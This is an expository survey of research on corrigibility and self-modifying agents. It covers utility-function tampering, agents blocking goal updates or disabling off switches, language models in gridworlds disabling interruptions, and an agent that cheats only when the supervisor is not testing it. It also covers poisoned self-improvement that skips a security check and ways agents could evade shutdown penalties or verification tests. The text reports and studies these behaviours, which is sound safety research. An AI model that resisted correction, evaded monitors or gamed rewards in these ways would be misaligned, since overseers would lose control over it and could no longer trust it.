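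Here $u_t$ is the utility that the agent's current utility function assigns to the next step, and $V_t(\pi_{t+1})$ is the utility that the same function assigns to everything afterwards if the new policy makes the decisions. An *ignorant* agent uses its current policy in place of $\pi_{t+1}$, so it predicts the future as though the change would not affect its choices. A *hedonistic* agent judges each future by the utility function it will have then, not the one it has now.

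Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

The hedonistic agent has every reason to type the command, because it will then score every future at 1 per step, and by Theorem 14 no policy can look better to it. Once it has typed the command, it no longer has a reason to play good chess. It might care only about staying on to enjoy its perfect score, or it might not care whether anyone shuts it down. Everitt and colleagues leave open what determines which of these happens.

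The ignorant agent sees no difference between typing the command and not typing it. Theorem 15 shows that its plan has the same value whichever policy it selects for the next step, so it might wreck itself by chance.

The realistic agent doesn't type the command, because it foresees that it would play worse afterwards and it judges that future by its present goal. Theorem 16 extends this to every later step. Suppose the agent starts out choosing perfectly. If a new policy would choose worse after some possible observation, the action that selects that policy has a lower value, so the agent doesn't take it. The next version therefore also chooses perfectly, and the same argument applies to each later version. However, the theorem doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened.

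Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already proved that an agent won't change its utility function, but the proof assumes that the agent changes itself only for a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues drop that assumption for realistic agents. In their model, the assumption would also protect an ignorant agent, because such an agent never sees a gain from changing its policy. But outside the model, harmful changes often bring some reward.

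### Accepting correction and avoiding damage

Everitt and colleagues say that if designers give a realistic agent the wrong goal, its foresight will lead it to resist their attempts to change that goal. If learning what people want would alter its utility function, the agent will also have an incentive to turn itself into one that no longer learns.

Suppose the warehouse robot expects to achieve 8 units if it carries on without an update. Its supervisors plan an update that would change its goal, after which it would achieve only 3 units as measured by its present goal. Blocking the update would reduce its total by 1 unit. If the robot predicts all this correctly, it blocks the update and achieves 7 units, but if it wrongly expects 7.5 units after the update, it allows the change.

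Now suppose the robot makes the same overestimate that led it to accept correction, but about deleting a file. Deletion would free memory worth 1 unit but damage the robot's navigation, leaving it with 3 units from its other work. The robot expects 7.5 units from that work after the deletion, so it values deletion at 8.5 units and deletes the file.

The same pattern appears in trained agents. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) is a set of small test environments. In one, an agent can pick up whisky on its way to some gold. The whisky gives a small reward but makes most of the agent's later moves random. In another, a supervisor may interrupt the agent unless it first disables its off switch.

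Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, trained four learning algorithms on versions of both grids:

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, updating on the actions it chose | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, updating on the actions that took place | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

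Q-learning ignores the supervisor's interruptions, as in the loading-dock example, but for the same reason it ignores the effect of the whisky. Evolution strategies, which search for whichever policy earns the most reward, take account of both.

Langlois and Everitt note that designers can get the right behaviour in both grids by choosing how the agent treats each kind of event. If they treat the random moves after drinking as part of the environment, a Q-learning agent can learn to avoid the whisky while still ignoring interruptions. But the designers must then predict which changes will be damage and which will be corrections.

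Language models show some of the same behaviour. Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, described the whisky to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash only as an "item" worth 5 points. With a fixed prompt, both models took it and lost control of most of their moves. After one round of reviewing their own rewards, both avoided it. In the off-switch grid, reviewing rewards did not stop Claude Sonnet 4.6 from disabling interruptions, because the rewards gave it no reason to stay interruptible. It stopped disabling them when it also received a warning each time it did so.

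A model may also accept interruption because it misunderstands what will happen. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, found that Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored close to the maximum on the hidden safety measure in the off-switch grid because it mistook the interruption tile for something to collect and walked into it. If the model had predicted the tile's effect more accurately, it might not have behaved safely.

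### How a small optimisation error grows

The proof of Theorem 16 needs every version of the agent to choose perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, ask what happens if the agent's first choice is only within $\varepsilon$ of the best. They find that by step $t$, the agent's current policy may be worse than its original one by as much as

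$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

To prove both limits, suppose the agent's changes to itself lose it $\delta$ units of future value, on average, as measured at step $t$. Discounted to the first step, that loss is $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$. The agent's first choice, which included what it would become, was within $\varepsilon$ of the best, so $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ can't exceed $\varepsilon$. Dividing by $\gamma^{t-1}$ gives the first limit. The second limit holds because the agent can't lose more than the total value available to it.

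The table uses a discount factor of 0.9. Its last column gives the corresponding limit for an agent that chooses perfectly but has slightly wrong beliefs.

| Step | Largest loss from an optimisation error of 0.1 | Largest loss from a belief error of 0.01 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.65 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 1.65 |
| 20 | 0.74 | 1.65 |
| 30 | 2.12 | 1.65 |
| 40 | 6.09 | 1.65 |
| 45 | 10 | 1.65 |

Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that comes close to the first limit. It earns 1 unit for the right action and 0 for the wrong one, and it passes control through a series of policies. With the numbers above, these policies take the right action for 44 steps and the wrong one from then on. Discounted to the first step, the lost units total only $0.9^{44} \times 10 \approx 0.097$, so the plan is within 0.1 of the best. From step 45 on, the agent earns nothing, although it could have earned 1 unit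 at every step.

A single unchanging policy could follow the same schedule, so this result doesn't require self-modification. Tětek and colleagues compare the self-modifying agent with one that can't change itself and stays within $\varepsilon$ of the best at every step. Self-modification can remove that guarantee, because the version that chooses at step 45 may no longer choose well.

This decline doesn't matter to an agent that really cares so little about the future. But designers often discount later rewards only because planning far ahead takes too much computation, and they may care about step 45 as much as step 1.

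### Why the loss from a belief error stays constant

An agent with false beliefs and perfect optimisation keeps choosing what is best by those beliefs. It never selects a version of itself that it expects to do worse, so its errors don't build up from one version to the next. Tětek and colleagues' limit on the loss is

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}-\frac{2}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)} = 20 - 18.35 \approx 1.65$$

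for $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$. A belief error of 0.01 means that the agent's probability for any event at the next step is within one percentage point of the truth. Over $k$ steps, its probability for any sequence of events can be wrong by at most $1 - 0.99^k$. Each step is worth at most 1 unit, so discounting these errors and adding them up shows that the agent misjudges the value of any policy by at most 0.83. It could overrate the policy it picks by that amount and underrate the best policy by the same amount, which gives 1.65.

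For example, suppose the robot earns 1 unit per step until it breaks permanently. One route never damages it, and another has a 2% chance of breaking it at each step. If the robot estimates a 1% chance for both routes, it has no reason to prefer the safe one and may always take the dangerous one. It then earns about 8.5 units on average, instead of the 10 it would earn on the safe route.

The loss from a belief error can be large even if it doesn't grow over time. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent can earn at most 100 units, and the limit on the loss from a 1% belief error is 99.5. The robot on the dangerous route would lose about 66. The higher discount factor also makes the limit for optimisation errors grow more slowly, so an error of 0.1 would take 689 steps to reach the maximum loss. Tětek and colleagues show that even if each belief error is equally likely to go in either direction,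 the expected loss is still at least a sixteenth of the worst-case limit.

An error in the utility function also causes a loss that doesn't grow, of at most 0.2 units for an error of 0.01 per step. But the limits for the different errors add up, so an agent with both optimisation error and false beliefs loses the constant guarantee.

### What the belief result assumes

Both papers assume *modification-independence*, meaning that the agent's beliefs and utility function depend on what happens in the world and not on which changes it has made to itself. This lets Everitt and colleagues prove their result without punishing self-modification, so the agent can still make useful changes such as speeding up its calculations. The assumption also rules out anything in the world responding directly to a change in the agent's code. For example, supervisors would break it if they inspected the robot's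 software each evening and shut the robot down when they found a change.

In one of Langlois and Everitt's experiments, an agent could do a task in reality or in a simulation, and could do it honestly or cheat by exploiting a flaw in the reward. If it chose reality, a supervisor first tested its policy in the simulation and stopped the run if it cheated there. The agent trained with Q-learning cheated in both, and the supervisor caught it. The agent trained with evolution strategies was honest in the simulation and cheated in reality.

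Another assumption, that the agent knows what each modification will do, matters more for self-prediction. Everitt and colleagues make this assumption and name relaxing it as an important next step. Tětek and colleagues keep it. The belief errors they model cover only what the agent will observe in the world, not which policy it will have after a change.

An agent's errors about its own later policy behave like optimisation errors. Suppose the robot installs an update that it believes is harmless, but a bug will stop it from doing any useful work from step 45 onwards. Discounted to the first step, its error about the update's value is only 0.097 units, but at step 45 it loses everything. If an agent misjudges the value of each change by up to $\delta$, its first choice is within $2\delta$ of the best, so its loss can grow to $2\delta/\gamma^{t-1}$ by step $t$. This follows from combining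 two of Tětek and colleagues' results, though they don't draw the conclusion themselves.

An agent with a model of itself can still predict badly. AIXI, a theoretical ideal of an agent that learns any computable environment, takes its own policy as fixed, like the ignorant agent. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls such agents "dualistic" because they aren't part of the world they reason about. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study a version that predicts its own actions and its observations together. For some sequences of actions, this version fails to learn even an environment that repeats each action back. Its hypotheses don't include its own way of choosing actions, which is a case of misspecification. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the agent would choose such a sequence itself, and a small correction to its probabilities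 lets it learn any deterministic environment.

The constant limit also assumes that the size of the belief error is fixed, but an agent that changes how it learns could make its beliefs worse. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, study a learner that changes itself whenever it can prove that the change immediately raises its utility. They assume that its data come independently from one unchanging source. The learner keeps a general guarantee of learning from enough examples if and only if there is a fixed limit on the complexity of all the models it could reach.

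In one example from Wang and colleagues, a learner sorts points on a line into two groups with a polynomial and can keep raising its degree to fit the data better. With ten points, a polynomial of degree nine can fit any labels, even random ones, so a perfect fit is no evidence that it will classify an eleventh point correctly. Wang and colleagues propose accepting a change only if it improves results on separate data by a set margin and keeps the model below a cap on complexity. This rule protects learning but does not test whether the agent still accepts shutdown.

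### Worst cases and missing corrections

Tětek and colleagues stress that agents with small optimisation errors won't all do as badly as the limit allows. They expect more realistic models of error to give similar long-run growth, but they haven't proved it. They also ask whether an agent that knew about its own errors would be more reluctant to change itself. In their model that knowledge might not help, because the agent could make the same errors when reasoning about them.

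Real systems can adopt harmful changes without detecting the harm. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on a system that can rewrite both its working agent and its method of improving that agent. After training on poisoned benchmark tasks, the system added an instruction to skip a standard security check on web connections. Later versions kept the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after more training on clean tasks. Pu and colleagues find that research on such systems has focused more on gains in ability than on whether limits on behaviour and human intervention still work.

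Tětek and colleagues' model also has no way for people to correct the agent. If people restored the original version every ten steps, and that version started within 0.1 of the best each time, the loss could never exceed about 0.26. But this would work only if the changed version let people restore the original.

People might instead wait for signs of decline. *SAHOO* (2026) proposes an index of "goal drift" that combines several measures of change over cycles of self-improvement. Such an index could catch a gradual decline, but an index based only on the agent's actions would show nothing wrong with Tětek and colleagues' worst-case agent until step 45.

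### What follows for shutdown

Theorem 16 guarantees that the agent's later choices are as good by its original goal as the original agent's choices would be, but they may not be the same choices. If the original agent strictly prefers to obey a stop command, its later versions will obey it too in any situation the agent actually reaches. If the agent is indifferent between leaving its button alone and blocking it, a later version may block it. An agent with a perfect indifference payment is indifferent in this way when blocking carries no penalty.

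The claim that a realistic agent will resist correction by people is an inference, not part of the theorem, because in Everitt and colleagues' model only the agent can change its policy or goal. The inference is reasonable when the agent can prevent a change, because it then faces the same choice as the warehouse robot with its pallet.

The claim that an agent's willingness to shut down will decay exponentially is also a conjecture, because Tětek and colleagues measure lost utility. An agent that has lost all 10 units might ignore its off switch or might have switched itself off. The constant limit on utility lost to belief errors doesn't protect shutdown either. If ignoring a stop command loses 1 unit by the correct utility function, an agent can ignore it and stay well within a limit of 1.65.

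A stop command may be especially vulnerable because it is rare. Tětek and colleagues point out that an agent can stay within $\varepsilon$ of the best on average while adopting a policy that fails badly after an unlikely observation. Suppose the robot's goal rewards obedience so strongly that the robot would lose 9 units by mishandling a stop command at the next step. If it thinks the chance of a command is 1%, it expects a policy that mishandles the command to lose only 0.09 units on average. A robot that optimises to within 0.1 could adopt that policy at once, rather than after 45 steps of decline. If the true chance is 5%, the average loss is 0.45, and a robot that knew this would have rejected the policy.

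## Whether successors stay correctable

The robot adopts a policy that mishandles stop commands because it considers a command unlikely. An agent whose reward is adjusted to make it perfectly indifferent to being stopped can make the same choice even if all its forecasts are correct, because it gains nothing by keeping its successors obedient.

### Machines that ignore the stop command

Soares and colleagues' Theorem 6, which explained the missing safe-halt code on the building site, also covers the agents and machines that an agent creates. It compares two first actions, $a^*$ and $a^\#$. The first is better for the agent's ordinary goal by $\varepsilon$, and the second is better for its shutdown goal by $\delta$:

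$$v_N(a^*) - v_N(a^\#) = \varepsilon > 0, \qquad v_S(a^\#) - v_S(a^*) = \delta > 0.$$

$v_S(a)$ is the value the agent expects under its shutdown goal if it takes action $a$ and someone presses the button. The agent prefers $a^*$ no matter how small $\varepsilon$ is or how large $\delta$ is.

Suppose the warehouse robot is choosing software for a fleet of forklifts. One program obeys stop commands. The other ignores them and gets 0.01 units more work done, but a shutdown with the forklifts still moving scores 1,000 units lower on the shutdown goal. As with the safe-halt code, the correcting term makes up for that loss, so the robot chooses the disobedient program. It would choose a disobedient new version of itself for the same reason.

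A better world model would not change this. Designers could supply an obedient program that takes less work to install than any alternative, and the robot would use that program if it correctly predicted that installing it would take less work.

Soares and colleagues trace the problem to a conflict between their fourth and fifth requirements. An agent that does exactly what its ordinary goal recommends until someone presses the shutdown button can't also give up some of that goal to keep its machines stoppable. The paper leaves open how much the agent should give up. Preserving shutdown "at all costs" is a bad answer, because the agent might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

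If the penalty for building disobedient machines is limited, whether the agent tests them depends on its forecasts. Suppose designers subtract 10 units from a robot's score whenever it builds a machine that ignores stop commands, and running a reliable test lowers the score by 1 unit. The robot tests a machine only if it puts the chance of disobedience above 10%. If it estimates 5% when the true figure is 50%, it skips the test and half its machines are disobedient. With a penalty of 10,000 units, it would test whenever it put the chance above 0.01%, but if the test were slightly unreliable, it might repeat it many times.

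### Trusting a smarter successor

An agent can check a simple machine by working through its program. But an agent often builds a successor to make better choices than it can, and if it could predict all those choices, it would already choose as well itself. Fallenstein and Soares (2015), in *Vingean Reflection*, name this problem after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is to predict something smarter than oneself. A weak chess player can't predict a strong program's moves but can predict that it will win. Similarly, an agent has to trust its successor based on how the successor makes decisions, without knowing what those decisions will be.

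*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies this problem for agents that act only on proofs. Suppose the warehouse robot takes an action only after proving from its axioms that the action leaves its off switch working. It is considering version 2, which follows the same rule with the same axioms but finds proofs faster. To approve version 2 without knowing which actions it will take, the robot needs the general principle that if the axioms prove an action is safe for the off switch, then the action is safe for it.

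The principle sounds harmless, but a theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955 rules it out. Take any claim $X$, such as "cutting this cable leaves the off switch working". If the axioms prove "if $X$ is provable, then $X$ is true", they also prove $X$ itself, whatever the cable does. The proof uses a sentence $L$ that means "if $L$ is provable, then $X$ is true":

1. Suppose $L$ is provable. The axioms can then also prove that $L$ is provable, because checking a proof is a mechanical task.
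2. Together with $L$, this gives a proof of $X$.
3. By the robot's principle, $X$ is therefore true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 show that if $L$ is provable, then $X$ is true. That is exactly what $L$ means, so they amount to a proof of $L$.
5. Since $L$ is now provable, $X$ follows.

A robot that accepted the principle for every action could therefore prove that cutting any cable was safe. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle. The robot can avoid it by giving version 2 weaker axioms, because stronger axioms can prove that weaker ones are reliable. But version 2 then has to give version 3 even weaker axioms, so each version can prove less than the one before. If the robot's axioms allow 100 such steps, it has to stop updating after 100 versions.

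Trusting successors too much also causes problems. Fallenstein and Soares discuss a "procrastination paradox", which could arise if each version of the robot had to make sure that somebody eventually tested the off switch. Version 1 proves that version 2 will make sure of this, so version 1 does other work. Version 2 reasons the same way about version 3, and so on, and nobody ever tests the switch.

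*Logical Induction*, by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), replaces proof with probability, describing a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes for longer. In the long run, the program comes to trust its own later probabilities. If it learns that it will later give a statement a probability of at least 95%, it gives the statement about 95% or more now. Löb's theorem does not prevent this, because the trust is only approximate and doesn't require a proof that the later beliefs are true.

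This result removes one obstacle to self-trust but gives little assurance about shutdown. It gives no date by which the trust becomes reliable, and the program is far too slow for practical use. It also covers only the same program's later beliefs, and a redesigned successor might have accurate beliefs but still ignore stop commands because of its goals.

Even if the robot has good reason to trust each new version, the risk of disobedience can build up over many handovers. Suppose the robot correctly estimates a 99% chance that each new version will obey stop commands. If failures are independent and no later version undoes them, the chance that the robot still obeys after 100 handovers is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%.

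### One omission from a list

Hudson's method rewards an agent as if it could refuse corrections and adds a bonus for accepting them. An extension treats the agent as also able to refuse corrections on behalf of any agents it creates, so the chance that someone will correct a new agent gives it no reason to avoid making that agent correctable. Hudson then assumes a known list of actions that create uncorrectable agents, or agents that would go on to create them. Each listed action carries a penalty larger than the difference in value between the agent's best and worst actions. Hudson proves that the agent never has a reason to take a listed action.

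The proof depends on the list being complete. In this example, the warehouse robot has four options and the penalty is 7.

| Option | Value before the penalty | On the list? | Value after the penalty |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Work alone | 10 | No | 10 |
| Train a correctable helper | 14 | No | 14 |
| Train an uncorrectable helper | 16 | Yes | 9 |
| Rent an uncorrectable helper | 15 | No, by mistake | 15 |

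The robot rents the uncorrectable helper. Raising the penalty to 7,000 would not change its choice, because the penalty applies only to listed actions. The robot would rent the helper even if it correctly predicted that the helper would ignore stop commands. Hudson does not work through such a case, but this result follows from the formula. The opposite mistake does less damage here. If designers listed all three kinds of helper, the robot would work alone and lose 4 units compared with training a correctable one.

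Hudson leaves a full definition of which actions create new agents to later work, and for now suggests approximating them as actions that train a neural network on an uncorrectable goal. That would miss renting a helper, or downloading and running one. Hudson also argues against relying on a list of ways to block shutdown, because people can't name them all and an AI may find some they missed, and the same objection applies to a list of ways to create agents.

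### What a test of the successor can show

Designers could allow only one way of creating new agents and make it copy the parent's safety goals exactly. Aran Nayebi recommends this in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, but points out that an attacker could overwrite those goals later. People would then need a way to test an agent after someone had modified it.

Nayebi proves that no procedure can correctly decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. The proof uses the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given computer program will eventually finish or run forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program. For any program, one could build a robot that only runs the program and, if it finishes, cuts the robot's stop-signal cable. The robot violates corrigibility exactly when the program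 finishes, so a test that worked for every robot would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

Nayebi extends the result to tests that use several proposed methods of overseeing AI, such as having two AIs debate a question in front of a judge. None of these tests can certify every safe agent for an unlimited time.

The result is about arbitrary agents, but many particular agents are easy to check. For example, a robot whose program can only switch it off will never cut a cable. People could also let a checker answer "don't know" and reject any successor that got that answer. Nayebi thinks people are unlikely to accept such restrictions on which agents they use. An agent choosing its own successor might be freer to insist on them, but it would have to turn down some successors that were both safe and more capable.

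Testing becomes possible if people care only about a fixed number of steps. Nayebi shows that a checker can then simulate the agent repeatedly and count violations without revealing private data such as the agent's weights, and that the time this takes stays manageable as agents get larger. But Tětek and colleagues' worst-case agent would pass a 44-step test, because it starts choosing wrongly at step 45.

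Rare violations can also go undetected. Nayebi defines an agent as safe if it has no chance of a violation within the chosen number of steps, but the test in the proof passes any agent whose estimated violation rate is below 25%. Suppose a successor ignores every stop command, but commands arrive in only 2% of the simulated runs. It would usually pass, because it violates corrigibility only in those runs. It would fail if the testers sent a stop command in every run.

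A stricter pass mark requires more runs. About 3,000 runs without a violation would give 95% confidence that the true rate was below 1 in 1,000, though not that it was zero. The result applies to the real environment only if the simulation matches it. If the simulated stop signal always arrives but the real one sometimes doesn't, the test doesn't show what the successor does when the signal is lost.

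### An agent that helps to repair itself

Each of these approaches tries to establish, before a successor starts work, that it is correctable. Paul Christiano (2017), an AI safety researcher, argues in a blog post also titled *Corrigibility* that it may be enough for an agent to start out roughly corrigible. He uses "corrigible" more broadly than Soares and colleagues, to include helping people find mistakes in the agent, keeping them informed and leaving them in control.

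The argument starts from an agent that acts on its overseer's short-term preferences, including the preference that the agent stay correctable. It switches off when the overseer presses the button because the overseer wants it to. The agent may be slightly wrong about many of the overseer's other preferences, but it can still predict that the overseer would want those errors fixed. It therefore helps to fix them and builds successors that do the same. Christiano calls the set of agents that are close enough for this to work a "basin of attraction". An agent anywhere in the basin becomes more correctable over time.

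Christiano contrasts this with an agent that accepts correction only because it shares the overseer's long-term values and expects correction to serve them. If such an agent has those values slightly wrong, it may come to see correction as an obstacle, so a small error can make the agent and the overseer adversaries.

The prediction that the argument depends on seems fairly easy to make. Christiano argues that an agent doesn't need an accurate model of people to predict that they want a robot to stop when they press the off button, or that they don't want it to lie to them. Yudkowsky has suggested that this only looks easy from a human point of view. Christiano replies that judging whether a plan would mislead someone is easier than inventing such a plan, so an agent clever enough to deceive people should also be able to predict that they would object. On this view, more capable agents are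 less likely to get this prediction wrong.

### What the agent has to notice and forecast

For errors to shrink, the agent has to notice where it differs from what people want, or at least report the facts that would let them notice. It also has to predict that they would want to fix the difference. When it helps design the next version, it has to predict whether the change will leave that version equally willing to report its flaws.

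Suppose the warehouse robot thinks its supervisors want pallets stacked by the doors. They keep moving the pallets away, so the robot asks why, and they correct its mistake. Now suppose the robot also believes that only the day staff are entitled to stop it. Nobody has tried to stop it at night, so this belief hasn't caused a problem. The robot correctly predicts that people want to know about its mistakes, but it doesn't recognize this belief as a mistake, so it doesn't report it and copies it into the next version.

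Hidden flaws can accumulate even while every measurement shows an agent improving. Suppose an agent starts with 20 flaws, and each revision repairs half of the existing flaws and adds 4 new ones. The number of flaws falls to 14, then 11, and eventually settles at 8. Now suppose that neither the agent nor its designers can see a quarter of the flaws, old or new, so those never get repaired. After 20 revisions, the visible flaws have fallen from 15 to about 6, but the hidden ones have risen from 5 to 25, so the total has grown from 20 to about 31.

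The calculation gives all flaws equal weight, but a flaw that stops the agent from reporting problems could slow the repair of all the others. Large repairs are also risky, because a redesign that replaces much of the agent might take it out of the basin.

Christiano accepts part of this. The argument applies mainly to situations like those in training, and an agent that has learned to be corrigible could still fail in unfamiliar ones. He therefore does not think learned corrigibility protects adequately against such failures, and suggests adversarial training, which means searching for situations where the agent fails and training it on them.

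### Making correction the only goal

Max Harms has developed the idea into a proposal called Corrigibility as Singular Target (CAST). The AI's only ultimate goal would be to empower its *principal*, the person or group it answers to, without manipulating them. Harms argues that an almost-corrigible AI would not protect itself from change and would therefore help its makers make it more corrigible (quoted in Gillen 2025, *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*).

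An AI with no other ultimate goal would avoid the indifferent agent's mistake because it would have nothing to weigh against correction. If the warehouse robot's only goal were to empower its supervisors, it would not use forklifts they couldn't stop just to get 0.01 units of extra work done. But it would still have to predict which forklifts they could stop, and what counts as empowering them.

Gillen sees a weakness in how CAST handles revisions. The AI helps people design its next version, and the only thing stopping it from changing that version to suit itself is that those people don't want it to. It may therefore have a reason to let them make certain mistakes. Harms relies on a strict preference against manipulation to prevent this. That preference would have to cover silence as well as lies, since the AI could let a mistake through by not mentioning it.

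MIRI's original idea, as Gillen describes it, was to build an AI that permanently understood that it might be flawed, and so kept many safeguards, including deference to its designers. The designers could fix its other properties by trial and error, but would have to get this one right in advance. Yudkowsky argues that people should not rely on corrigibility unless it is simple enough for them to write down and check. An AI might learn a principle that works while it is less capable than people, then behave in extreme ways when it reconsiders that principle once it is more intelligent. Christiano disagrees about how the principle would work. He thinks it would shape the way the AI reasons, so the AI would not treat it as a separate rule that it might later reinterpret.

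### Tests on a lake and storms at sea

Gillen's main objection is that trial and error stops helping once it has fixed the visible problems. Gillen compares AI developers to shipbuilders who can test only on a lake but must promise that the ship will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Lake tests reveal leaks, but to prepare for the storm, the builders need a theory of how waves, salt and rust will affect the parts. An AI meets its equivalent of the storm after it has run several large research projects, redesigned itself and thought hard about its own goals. Developers can train away any bad behaviour they notice but may not know whether they have removed its cause or only its symptoms.

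Gillen gives the example of an agent that defers to an overseer only when it thinks the overseer knows more than it does. Suppose version 1 of the warehouse robot thinks its supervisor knows more on 60% of questions, and version 5 thinks so on 1%. Every version follows the same rule and passes any test of whether it defers when it thinks she knows more, but version 5 almost never defers to her. If the robot overrates its own knowledge, she loses influence over it even sooner.

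The AI might warn people about such changes, but Gillen argues that it would usually be guessing about them, as its developers were. A commenter on the post asks why an AI couldn't report a problem as it started to appear, when it had some evidence of the change but was still willing to help. Gillen concedes that this is possible when the change is gradual, and that the growth of the AI's knowledge relative to its overseer's could be such a case. Other changes might happen too fast for a warning, for example when an AI examines a habit and immediately stops endorsing it.

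Gillen concludes that the trial-and-error route is almost certain to fail. Gillen bases that estimate on imagining flaws that would pass every test, but admits that this could lead people to count very unlikely flaws and overestimate the risk. Christiano gives no figure for the size of the basin, so developers can't use his argument to determine whether a particular agent is inside it. The robot whose deference falls from 60% of questions to 1% is consistent with both positions. It could report the decline at version 2, while its supervisor still had a say on many decisions, but only if it predicted that she would want to know.

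## Guarantees that state how much error they tolerate

Christiano's argument gives no figure for how wrong an agent can be and still become more correctable. Two recent designs are more specific about error. Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* puts an upper limit on the chance that an agent misbehaves when its goals and its planning are slightly off. Hudson's method implies a size of error below which an agent has no reason to block corrections.

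### Five scores in order of priority

Nayebi starts from the version of the off-switch game in which the robot and the person know different things. The robot chooses between acting, waiting and switching itself off by adding up five separate utilities, each of which works like a score:

1. *Deference* is +1 if the robot waits and −1 if it acts or switches itself off without waiting.
2. *Switch access* is 0 if the robot's move leaves its estimate of whether the off switch works unchanged, and falls towards −1 as that estimate changes.
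3. *Truthfulness* is +1 if everything the robot tells the person is true and −1 otherwise.
4. *Caution* is 0 if the move leaves a range of other goals as achievable as before, and falls towards −1 otherwise. It adapts attainable utility preservation, a method for limiting side effects.
5. *Task* is the ordinary value of the result, between $-B$ and $B$.

The robot multiplies each score by a weight, and the weights get smaller down the list:

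$$U = \alpha_1U_1+\alpha_2U_2+\alpha_3U_3+\alpha_4U_4+\alpha_5U_5.$$

Nayebi leaves the weights to the designers but requires gaps between them, so that no gain on the task can make up for a failure of deference, truthfulness or caution. With weights of 3, 2, 1, 0.1 and 0.01, and $B$ equal to 1, the warehouse robot's total is 3 − 1 − 0.1 − 0.01 = 1.89 if it waits but does as badly as possible on everything else. If it acts without waiting and does as well as possible on everything else, its total is −3 + 1 + 0.01 = −1.99. The robot therefore waits, whatever it expects its supervisor to say.

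In the original off-switch game, a robot that estimated a 1% chance of stock stopped asking when asking carried a penalty. Nayebi's robot still asks, because its forecast about the boxes affects only the task score, which can change the total by at most 0.02. By Theorem 1, a robot that chooses perfectly waits whenever it can, tells the truth and avoids every side effect that the caution score measures.

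The drawback is that the robot asks before every job, however routine. The supervisor also has to answer well. In one of Nayebi's examples, an action is worth −2 and shutting down is worth −1. A careless supervisor who approves everything gets −2, even though the robot behaves perfectly.

### From small errors to a failure rate

Theorem 2 allows for two kinds of error. *Planner error*, $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$, is the amount by which the robot's average total falls short of the best possible. The other, $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$, is the largest difference between the total that the robot has learned to calculate and the true total. Nayebi calls this model error, but it concerns the scores and not the robot's world model, so "score error" is a clearer name. The theorem combines them as

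$$\varepsilon = \varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}} + 4\,\varepsilon_{\text{model}}.$$

The factor of 4 is conservative. A score error can make the robot's own policy look better than it is and a safer policy look worse, which gives a factor of 2. The proof counts both effects twice, which raises the factor to 4.

Suppose the robot fails to wait in a fraction $P$ of cases. Waiting in those cases would raise its average total by at least $3.88P$, since 1.89 − (−1.99) = 3.88. If the robot is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, $P$ can't exceed $\varepsilon/3.88$. The same reasoning applies to lies and side effects:

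| Failure | Best total with the failure | Worst total without it | Gap | Highest failure rate if ε = 0.01 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Doesn't wait | −1.99 | 1.89 | 3.88 | 0.26% |
| Waits but lies | 2.01 | 3.89 | 1.88 | 0.53% |
| Waits and is truthful, but causes a side effect | 3.91 | 3.99 | 0.08 | 12.5% |

Adding the three limits gives Nayebi's bound:

$$P(\text{failure}) \le C\varepsilon, \qquad C = \frac{1}{3.88}+\frac{1}{1.88}+\frac{1}{0.08} \approx 13.3.$$

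An $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 therefore allows a failure rate of up to 13%. When $\varepsilon$ is above about 0.075, the bound exceeds 100% and no longer limits the failure rate. If the planner is perfect, this threshold corresponds to a score error of only 0.019, on a total score that can range from about −6 to 4.

Nearly all of $C$ comes from side effects. Even at an $\varepsilon$ of 0.075, the robot would fail to wait in less than 2% of cases, so deference tolerates much larger errors than the combined figure suggests. Designers can also lower $C$ by choosing better weights. Raising the weight on caution from 0.1 to 0.5 reduces $C$ to about 3, and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 then allows a failure rate of only 3%.

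However, these figures assume every side effect receives the full penalty of −1. With the original weights, if the mildest side effect scores −0.25, its gap shrinks to 0.005 and $C$ rises to about 201. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.005 is then enough to make the bound useless. The 2026 workshop version of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* suggests rounding small penalties up to a fixed size. This widens the gap but makes the robot treat trivial side effects as serious.

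Theorem 2 also covers the value of the robot's work. Suppose supervisors stop the robot whenever stopping is better, shutting down does no harm on average, and the task score averages 0.5 when nothing fails. Then, with the original weights and full penalties, the average task score is at least 0 if $\varepsilon$ is less than about 0.025.

### Why a low average error is not enough

The paper's abstract describes scores learned to a given mean-squared error, which is an average over cases. But Theorem 2 requires a limit on the error in every possible situation, which is a much stronger condition.

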